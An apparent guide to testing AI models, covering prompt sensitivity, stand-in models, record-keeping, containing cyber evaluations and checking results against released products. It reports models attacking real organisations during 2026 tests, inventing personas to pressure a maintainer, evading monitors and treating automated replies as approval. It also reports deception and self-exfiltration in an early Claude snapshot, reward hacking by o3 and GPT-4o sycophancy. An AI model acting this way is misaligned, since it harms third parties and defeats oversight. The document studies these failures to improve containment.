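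The main objection is that a lower score on a fixed prompt doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. Chen and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's decline to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. That version might have done much better with a different prompt. The change is still a problem for developers whose software depends on the old prompt, but someone who wants to know whether GPT-4 got worse at mathematics would need to try several prompts.

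The study also compared only two dates. *ChatLog* (2023) criticises this approach. It instead put the same questions to ChatGPT every month, and some every day, to catch smaller changes. Comparing a March version with a June version also can't show whether either version changed while keeping the same name.

Researchers can now request dated versions of many models and look up when those versions will be shut down. OpenAI's API can also report a model's shutdown date automatically.

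### Using an open model as a stand-in

Testing an open model in place of a closed one only works if the two fail in similar ways. Testers may want to do this when the closed model is about to be retired, costs too much or is off limits for attacks.

The evidence is mixed, and much of it is indirect. Gao and colleagues compared text from 13 models and found that models from the same family usually wrote more similarly than unrelated models of the same size. This suggests choosing a stand-in from the same developer, although some OpenAI models wrote very differently from each other. Similar writing also doesn't guarantee similar weaknesses. Khodayari and colleagues, and Nakibly and Babo, each tested several models with identical planted instructions, and some models obeyed far more often than others.

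gpt-oss is a reasonable stand-in for OpenAI's closed models of the same period, because OpenAI trained it with similar methods. On a test of social bias, OpenAI considers gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini about equal. But gpt-oss did better on questions that lacked the information needed to answer them (87% against 82%) and worse on questions that supplied it (90% against 95%). A researcher studying either kind of mistake would get a somewhat distorted picture of o4-mini from gpt-oss.

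The gap in ability also varies by task. When it was released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations. On a general knowledge exam, it trailed o3 by 6 points in French and almost 16 in Yoruba, so it would be a poor substitute in a study of how o3 treats Yoruba speakers. The gpt-oss weights haven't changed since, but OpenAI has moved on to the GPT-6 series, so gpt-oss is now much further behind the company's best models. Newer open models may be closer. A tester can measure the current gap on her own task by giving both models the same harmless version of it.

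A stand-in is most useful for rehearsal. In the earlier example of a web page that tries to extract a user's address, the tester could try hundreds of wordings on a local model and fix the bugs in her harness. If she has permission, she could then try only the few successful wordings on the closed model, which would send far fewer attacks to the hosted service. However, she might discard a wording that would have worked only on the closed model, and if every wording fails on the stand-in, she still knows very little about the hosted service.

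### The record to keep

Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs to know exactly what the tester ran. For a local model, the best identifier is a hash, a short string computed from the weight files that changes if anyone alters them. For a hosted model, the tester has to give the dated name instead.

The number of attempts is especially important when comparing scores. In its hacking tests, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so its scores aren't comparable with those from tests that allow one attempt per puzzle.

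| What to record | Local copy | Hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the weight files and any compression | Full dated name and the company hosting it |
| Settings | Reasoning level, temperature, random seed, length limit and standing instructions | The same where the service allows it, plus the API version |
| Harness | Code version, conversation format, tools, retries and blocked websites | The same, plus any known filters or exemptions on the account |
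| Serving conditions | Software version and hardware | A saved set of answers to fixed prompts, for later comparison |
| Date | First and last day of testing | The same, plus the announced shutdown date |
| Runs | Attempts per task, discarded attempts and the rule for counting a success | The same, with refusals and service errors counted separately |

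## Keeping a test inside its boundary

Restricted access doesn't protect third parties if the model can still reach the internet. In 2026, models under test attacked real organisations several times, although nobody intended it. The testers included a government institute, a specialist security firm and two leading AI companies.

### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI measures hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In late July 2026, it was comparing a new range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Virtual machines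 separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but not from the internet.

OpenAI (2026), whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, reports that the prompt listed the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't. The prompt didn't specify what they could use the internet for.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. The institute declared an incident, stopped all related tests and shut off internal access to its most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July,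 up to three days before anyone noticed it.

Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 17 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so comparing runs is fairer. Mythos went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol in 1 of its 35. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

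In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer to accept the malicious code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The institute has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that several attempts came close and that only people's vigilance stopped them.

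UK AISI had some warning. A week before the alert, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In its incident report, the institute admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

### The open connection at Irregular

Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies before release, intended its tests to run offline. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented the company's name and believed it matched nothing real, but their check missed a little-known website. The environment also had a live internet connection by mistake. The model's instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and the vast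 majority of runs stayed there, but in a handful the model attacked the real site.

One of those models, OpenAI's, got in through a basic security weakness, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July and had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, all involving Irregular's environments:

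- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
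- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. It found those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

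Other Irregular customers made disclosures after Anthropic did. Irregular attributes all these disclosures to the issue Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, so several companies may be describing attacks on the same website. Irregular traces the issue to one scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, which suggests that the open connection mattered more than the unlucky name.

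### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, and this time the environment really was isolated. According to Anthropic's summary of OpenAI's disclosure, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and then reached Hugging Face's live systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI later confirmed its source. The article also lists a similar incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files. The country's prime minister confirmed that incident in September.

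| Test | Intended boundary | What failed | Who was affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools | No stated limits on internet use; no live monitoring; agents went beyond their targets | An open-source maintainer and other GitHub users | Security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers |
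| Irregular: an OpenAI model | A simulated network with no internet | Open connection; invented name matched a real site | The site's owner | Irregular told OpenAI, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular |
| Irregular: Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | The same; the model continued after recognising a real company | The company and the people in its database | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |
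| Irregular: Mythos 5 | The same | Open connection; the model explained away signs that the internet was real | Owners of 15 systems, including a security company | The same review |
| Irregular: Anthropic's research model | The same | Open connection; the model looked for targets elsewhere | One company | The same review |
| Irregular: early Claude Opus 4.6, January | The same | Open connection; the model couldn't abort its task | Third parties that Anthropic hasn't named | Transcripts that Anthropic found in August |
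| OpenAI's internal test, July | An isolated environment | Models exploited an unknown flaw to get out | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach |

In most of these cases, nobody was watching closely enough to stop the attack while it happened. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review went wrong, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six. The victims couldn't be relied on to notice either, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement had detected the intrusion.

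### Misconfiguration, unclear instructions and overreach

These incidents combine three kinds of failure, which need different remedies. In a misconfiguration, the environment isn't what the tester thinks it is. Unclear instructions leave the model without a stated limit. A model exceeds its authority when it goes past a limit it had enough information to recognise.

At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up. In its July post, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it had no internet access and hadn't stated which systems were in scope. On this account, Claude had some excuse for treating a reachable website as part of the exercise.

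Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation, and concedes that it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers edited the evidence the models had seen and restarted them from points in the original transcripts. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

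Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target, since the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of scope would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but much less with Mythos 5. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

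In some runs at UK AISI, a faulty prompt also contributed by leading the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without leaving the permitted area. But agents also left it in runs where they had everything they needed.

UK AISI tested the effect of clearer instructions in September, this time with a simulated internet. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The institute then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

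OpenAI reports the opposite trend, that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The two results come from different tests, and UK AISI had turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, so both results may be right. Anyone designing containment should plan for the worse one.

### Realism and isolation

The September test harmed nobody because every person and project that Astra attacked was simulated. UK AISI thinks the main weakness of simulation is that the model may spot signs of it and behave differently. Irregular argues for controlled internet access because a test without it may miss what real attackers, who use the internet, could do with the model.

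This argument is strongest when the claim depends on the live internet, and weaker for the July test, where the agents were supposed to use the connection to download tools. A tester can install the likely tools beforehand, or let the agent read from a private copy of a software library. The agent won't have the tools she didn't think of, which may lower the model's score somewhat, but it will have no way to contact a stranger.

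Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range so far, suggests that isolated tests can still be demanding. It simulates a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying it ran every evaluation with the internet off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, behaviour that none of its earlier ranges had produced.

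Zero Energy was also misconfigured. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a fault in the simulated router let the models reach protected systems that should have taken more work to reach. This made the result harder to interpret but, unlike the mistake at Irregular, did not expose real companies. The range was also unrealistic because it had no real users and no security team to respond to an attack, and connecting it to the internet would not have fixed either problem.

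Leaving a model's safeguards on during a test can also limit the danger. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it first reported. Safeguards like these have to be off for a test of raw hacking ability, but they can stay on for many other tests.

Newer models may also be less likely to go out of bounds. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But 30% is still far too high for a tester to rely on the model to stay in bounds.

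### A containment procedure

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. These practices and the incidents suggest a procedure that also suits smaller tests, such as the earlier one of an assistant that might forward an invoice to a stranger.

1. Write down the scope. It should list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and the prompt should repeat them. Anthropic recommends phrasing limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, as it did at Irregular, the model can take whatever it reaches for part of the simulation. The tester should also confirm that the task can be solved within the scope, since a faulty prompt at UK AISI suggested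 otherwise.

2. Block the network by default and check the block before every run. Anthropic allows one outside connection, to the model itself. The simplest check is to try to open an outside page from within the environment, which would have exposed the mistake at Irregular. For the most capable models, Anthropic also wants the model to look for ways out before the evaluation begins. People should supervise this closely, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The Hugging Face breach justifies the extra trouble, although a rehearsal may not find every unknown flaw.

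3. Use invented names that can't lead to a real site. Irregular's name check failed once, and Irregular points out that people constantly register new domains, so a name that is free today may belong to someone next month. The internet's naming system reserves the endings *.test* and *.invalid*, which nobody can register. An assistant that wrongly emails an invoice to an address ending in *.invalid* has sent it nowhere. If such an ending would make the simulation too obvious, the tester can register a domain of her own.

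4. Use disposable credentials and synthetic data. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, so the tester should cancel every credential and wipe the environment after each run. The key that pays for the model should stay outside the environment. Personal details should too. In April, UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, and it worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

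5. Monitor outgoing traffic during the test. The alert at UK AISI came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the evaluation. Monitors that only read a model's reasoning are less dependable. Anthropic found that its new ones would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that it was in a simulation. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to. Blocking the network also makes monitoring easier. Irregular struggled to pick out the few harmful actions in logs full of permitted attacks, but in a sealed environment any attempt to connect outside is suspicious.

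6. Set stop conditions that software can enforce. Anthropic's incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so some of it probably happened while staff were asleep. A forbidden connection should end the run and alert a person, who decides whether to restart it. If the model asks for permission, the automatic answer should be no. The model also needs a way to give up, because the early Opus 4.6 attacked third parties after failing to abort its task.

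7. Agree whom to notify. The list should include the provider, the company hosting the test, and someone who can shut it down at night. It should also set out how to find and warn an affected stranger. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the three organisations on the following Monday. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert. The tester's contract has to permit these warnings, since a model's outputs may be confidential.

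A tester who pastes made-up emails into a prompt needs very little of this procedure. It becomes worthwhile once the model can run code, open links or send anything, and she should set up the network block first.

### How the testing rules changed

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the July incidents and briefly paused its own, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports. Both had resumed by 31 August. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its practices, which it also follows internally. It also built a classifier for its own evaluations that detects escape attempts and unexpected internet connections, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the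 behaviour seen in the incidents, but it hasn't published an outside test of them.

The practices don't apply to customers who use models with their safeguards in place. The document therefore sets no containment rules for a researcher who uses free credits on Claude, even if her agent can browse the web.

On 4 August, OpenAI announced a review of its rules. It covered how to identify risky evaluations, when to grant internet access or lower safeguards, and how testers should handle credentials, decide when to stop, and report incidents. UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default in its cyber ranges. It is also adding real-time monitoring and checks that each task is solvable as intended.

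Anthropic's practices come closest to a published containment standard, but they are one company's conditions for its own partners. Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI plans to take part. UK AISI released a free sandboxing toolkit in August 2025, almost a year before the July incident, which suggests that the institute's problem was the decision to leave internet access on rather than a lack of software. In October 2026, the institute published its views on technical best practice for AI developers.

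The new rules will take up testers' time. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and Anthropic wants partners to test their sandboxes at length before they begin. A tester should ask to test her sandbox before her access period starts, perhaps with an older model.

The rules also give providers more influence over outside tests. Anthropic will work with evaluators to decide whether a test that needs the internet can go ahead, and OpenAI's review covers similar requests. Providers have good reason to be involved, because their models could attack third parties. But a provider could use this power to block a realistic test that might embarrass it. If a provider refuses internet access, the tester should say so in the report and explain which conclusions depend on a simulation.

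## Checking whether a result holds for the released product

A well-contained test usually runs on a system that differs from the released product. The tester may have cut off internet access, used a fake mailbox, switched off a filter and tested a checkpoint that the company later trained further. These choices can all be sensible, but the product may be safer or more dangerous than the system tested, so anyone who relies on the result has to check whether it still applies.

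### How the product can differ

Each of the differences below can mislead in both directions.

| What differs | Why the product may be worse than the test suggests | Why it may be better |
|---|---|---|
| Later training | An update that makes the model friendlier also makes it more compliant | The company fixes the fault before release |
| Standing instructions | A business customer's instructions push the model towards a harmful task | The product's instructions forbid what the bare model does |
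| Filters and monitors | The tested version had filters that some customers' access lacks | The tester had the filters switched off |
| Routing between models | The product sends some requests to a smaller, weaker model | It sends sensitive requests to a more cautious one |
| Tools | The product can send, buy or delete things that the tested model could only write about | The product asks for confirmation, and the harness didn't |
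| Memory | A planted instruction that the assistant saved last week affects today's answer | Earlier sessions reveal a misuse that a single session hides |
| Long conversations | The model gives way after fifty messages, but the test stopped at five | The test relied on a long scripted conversation that hardly any user would have |
| Mix of users | Many customers write in languages or bring problems that the test left out | The test consisted of attacks that ordinary customers never try |

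Safeguards alone can change a result considerably. In the system card for its 2025 model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reports an average safety score of 88% on three sets of coding requests, some clearly prohibited and others borderline or harmless. With the company's full set of defences, the score rose to nearly 100%. Someone who saw only the first score would overestimate how much harmful code the product produces, but the second score doesn't measure what an attacker could get from the model after defeating the safeguards.

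Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, and to reproduce its filters, memory, session handling and tools. It also warns that tools can return malformed output or stop working. A test with a simulated mailbox that always responds correctly doesn't show how an assistant would handle a faulty one.

No test can reproduce every customer's version, because memory, routing and standing instructions differ between customers. A tester can instead pick the differences most likely to change her result and vary those. For the browsing assistant in the earlier example, she would probably start with the confirmation step and the structure of the page, and leave the mix of languages until later.

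### A fault in an early version of Claude

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage, under contract to Anthropic. It found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. In some runs the model fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised against deploying that version, even inside Anthropic.

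Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour and attributes most of it to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful standing instructions. Most of Apollo's tests directly tested this weakness by telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful standing instructions. Restoring the dataset wasn't enough, so Anthropic also changed its training in other ways. Early snapshots complied almost every time a developer's instructions asked them to help sell sham medical products, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

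Apollo's findings therefore shouldn't be taken as a description of the Claude Opus 4 that customers received. But the evidence that the final model behaved well is weaker than the evidence that the snapshot behaved badly. When Anthropic published the system card, it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It inferred from its own tests of similar scenarios that the model was roughly in line with others it had released. The inference is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Apollo had repeated its tests.

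Anthropic acknowledges that another early fault is still largely present in the final version. Once the model believed that it had already begun to copy itself off the company's servers, it usually carried on, and Anthropic added training against this only very late. Readers can't tell from an early finding alone whether the company fixed the fault. They also need to know which tests were repeated on the final version.

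### Two versions of o3

OpenAI's o3 shows how far a score can fall between preview and release. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, publishes grid puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to announce results for a model now known as o3-preview. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the model scored 75.7% on a set of semi-private puzzles within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 four months later. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

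Missing answers don't explain the gap. At the medium setting, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%. At the high setting, o3 answered just 37 puzzles and got 82% of them right. ARC Prize warns against treating that figure as a score, though it is close to the preview's result, because the answers that came back first were more often correct.

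The released o3 was a different model from the preview. It also accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Customers couldn't give it as much computing as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on three-quarters of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but didn't train the released model directly on the puzzles. Because so much changed at once, the scores don't show how much each change contributed.

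In a test for dangerous abilities, an error in this direction mostly leads to excess caution. The same error would matter more to a business that had planned a product around the December score. When OpenAI released o3, ARC Prize sensibly added a note to its December post saying that the released version was not the one it had tested. Anyone who publishes results on a preview could do the same.

### Which version of o3 the safety testers had

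In April 2025, the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). A former technical employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints that the company then continues to develop (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

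OpenAI describes the o3 tests more favourably. It says that outside assessors received the launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, it said the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks.

These accounts can both be true. Even if one evaluator had more than two weeks, others may have had only days. An assessor who receives a launch candidate may also not have time to test it. OpenAI's system card for o3 describes METR's 15 days of work as an evaluation of earlier checkpoints. UK AISI had an early version of the safeguards. The red-teamers who tested how o3 handled images used several checkpoints, and OpenAI combined their results, which could have made a fault in one checkpoint harder to see.

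Applying METR's estimate to the released o3 therefore relies on OpenAI's assurance that little changed. The assurance may well be right, but a similar one about the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot would have been wrong. Testers could check it quickly by rerunning only a fixed sample of their tasks on the launch candidate.

The gap between the tested model and the released product is larger when the tests were run on an older model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which involve custom data and fine-tuning, only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but none for newer models. If the newer model is more capable, the older model's result will understate the risk.

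### The same model with a different budget or harness

Two tests of the same model can still give different results if their token budgets differ. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK AISI cyber range on which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have underestimated what an attacker with a larger budget could do. Scores were still rising at 100 million, so even that result is only a lower bound.

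Whether a large budget is realistic depends on the attacker. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. If an attack works in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, the attacker pays an average of $200 per success. That would be a lot for a prank but little for a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars. The calculation assumes that the attacker can keep trying, which a provider might prevent by suspending suspicious accounts.

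The harness can matter just as much. On OpenAI's own cyber ranges, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a session as it grows. Testing without compaction would understate what the model can do for a customer whose software has it. UK AISI used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that repeated its attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards at every turn. The result applies to attackers who would build something similar, and overstates what someone typing into the chat app is likely to achieve.

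OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. This is sensible for testing OpenAI's products. OpenAI also proposes Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' coding agents. This is more questionable, because Codex may suit OpenAI's models best. A tester could check for this by running part of the comparison in another company's harness.

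### Deciding what counts as a success

Scoring rules can change an estimate as much as the budget does. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, at roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successful attempts were reward hacking. When METR counted only the successes without reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI.

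The lower figure is a better guide to how much real work the model can do. But the excluded attempts, in which the model cheated, are also evidence about the product, because customers get the same model. A programmer might receive code that passes her tests but doesn't work. Customers may not see cheating as often as it occurred on the benchmark, because a benchmark with an exploitable scorer may offer more chances to cheat than ordinary work does.

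Finding these cases takes time. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods researchers used to look for cheating by o3. On one group of tasks, they looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs by hand. When they found cheating, they read every run of that task and found many more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. On other tasks, scores were capped and cheating wouldn't stand out, so they used a second model to search the outputs. Both methods also flagged many runs with no cheating.

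A model can cheat more often on some tasks than its overall rate suggests. According to OpenAI's summary, METR detected reward hacking in about 1% of o3's attempts overall. But on a task that involved speeding up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for instance by altering the timer. The second figure is more relevant to a customer who mainly wants the model for that sort of work.

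The choice of tasks also limits where a score applies. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks. A law firm can infer very little from a six-hour horizon on these tasks about the length of legal tasks the model could complete.

### When a model suspects a test

Apollo Research's results for GPT-5.5, described earlier, are hard to apply to the released product for another reason. The model showed signs of suspicion in 52% of samples, but only when Apollo warned it about the consequences of high scores. The test depends on this warning, because a model has no reason to underperform without it, but the warning also seems to have made the model suspicious.

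GPT-5.5 scored at least 99.6% on all of these tests. It may show its abilities just as readily when it doesn't suspect a test, but this experiment can't establish that. A tester can compare runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. If the results are better in runs with those signs, the overall score is probably too favourable. Similar results in both groups are mildly reassuring.

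Anthropic looked for similar remarks in 414 transcripts of simulated conversations with the final Claude Opus 4. An automated classifier flagged five transcripts, compared with 18 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same environments. The remarks nearly always came late in a conversation, after the researchers had seen how the model behaved. This makes the earlier behaviour more believable, but Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how far such comments reflect a difference between simulated and real situations. Its figures also aren't comparable with Apollo's, because the two used different scenarios and different methods for spotting suspicion.

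A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. If it recognises a scenario as fictional, it may behave badly because the story seems to call for it. Anthropic notes that Apollo's tests of the early Opus 4 snapshot used toy names such as "SocialMedia Co.", which makes the absolute level of risk uncertain. Anthropic still took the results seriously because the snapshot behaved much worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

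### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can test the right version on real users and still miss a fault. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear, and that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

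The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the problem worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

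Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts rather than live users, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and launched the update.

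None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The A/B test was also poorly suited to finding it. It tracked users' ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product, so it relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem. A flattering model is likely to get high ratings in a trial, just as it does in training. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it wouldn't have shown whether the answers were good for them.

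By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Outside testers would have had little warning that their earlier results no longer applied. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update proactively, and its release notes lacked detail. A researcher who had measured flattery in ChatGPT the week before might have published a reassuring figure that was already out of date. She could have caught the change by repeating a few of her prompts on the day of publication.

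OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer for an "alpha" phase before launches, block a launch over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good, and announce even subtle updates. This account is OpenAI's own, but it is fairly unflattering, since OpenAI admits that it launched the model despite its experts' doubts. Only those experts had noticed anything wrong. When people who know a model well feel uneasy about it but every metric looks fine, a tester should find out what is bothering them and build a test for it.

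### What a thousand clean runs can show

Even a test on the exact product, with the right measure, covers only a sample of what users will do. Suppose a tester runs an assistant 1,000 times and it never leaks data. If the true chance of a leak is *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no leaks at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

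*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer quickly. If the product handles 10 million comparable sessions, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 leaks. The test can't rule out that many, though the real number may be zero. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the test would still find no leaks about 90% of the time, and the product would leak about 1,000 times.

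The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent. If the tester used 50 prompts 20 times each, and each prompt either always or never causes a leak, she has really tested only 50 things. The upper bound rises to nearly 6%.
- The sessions are comparable. Suppose a quarter of real sessions are long conversations, which she never tried, and 2% of them leak. That alone would cause 50,000 leaks in 10 million sessions, well above her supposed maximum.
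- She catches every leak. If her software notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.6%.
- The product stays the same. The bound applies to the version she tested, with the same filters and tools.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from sampling. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean runs, which would cost $300,000 at $10 each. She still wouldn't know how the model behaves in the long conversations she left out, so she would learn more by spending some of the money on testing those.

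Singapore AISI suggests identifying outcomes that are unacceptable even once, however well the system performs overall, and fixing and retesting any that occur. If leaking a user's address is one of these, the tester might do better to use her 1,000 runs on the strongest attacks she can devise. She would be more likely to find a leak, but she couldn't use the results to estimate how often ordinary users would see one.

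### Comparing a snapshot with the product

The same tester might run one set of tasks on a dated snapshot and again on the finished product. Suppose the snapshot fails in 12 of 400 trials (3%) and the product in 28 of 400 (7%). The difference is 4 percentage points. To see how much of it could be due to chance, she calculates a 95% interval:

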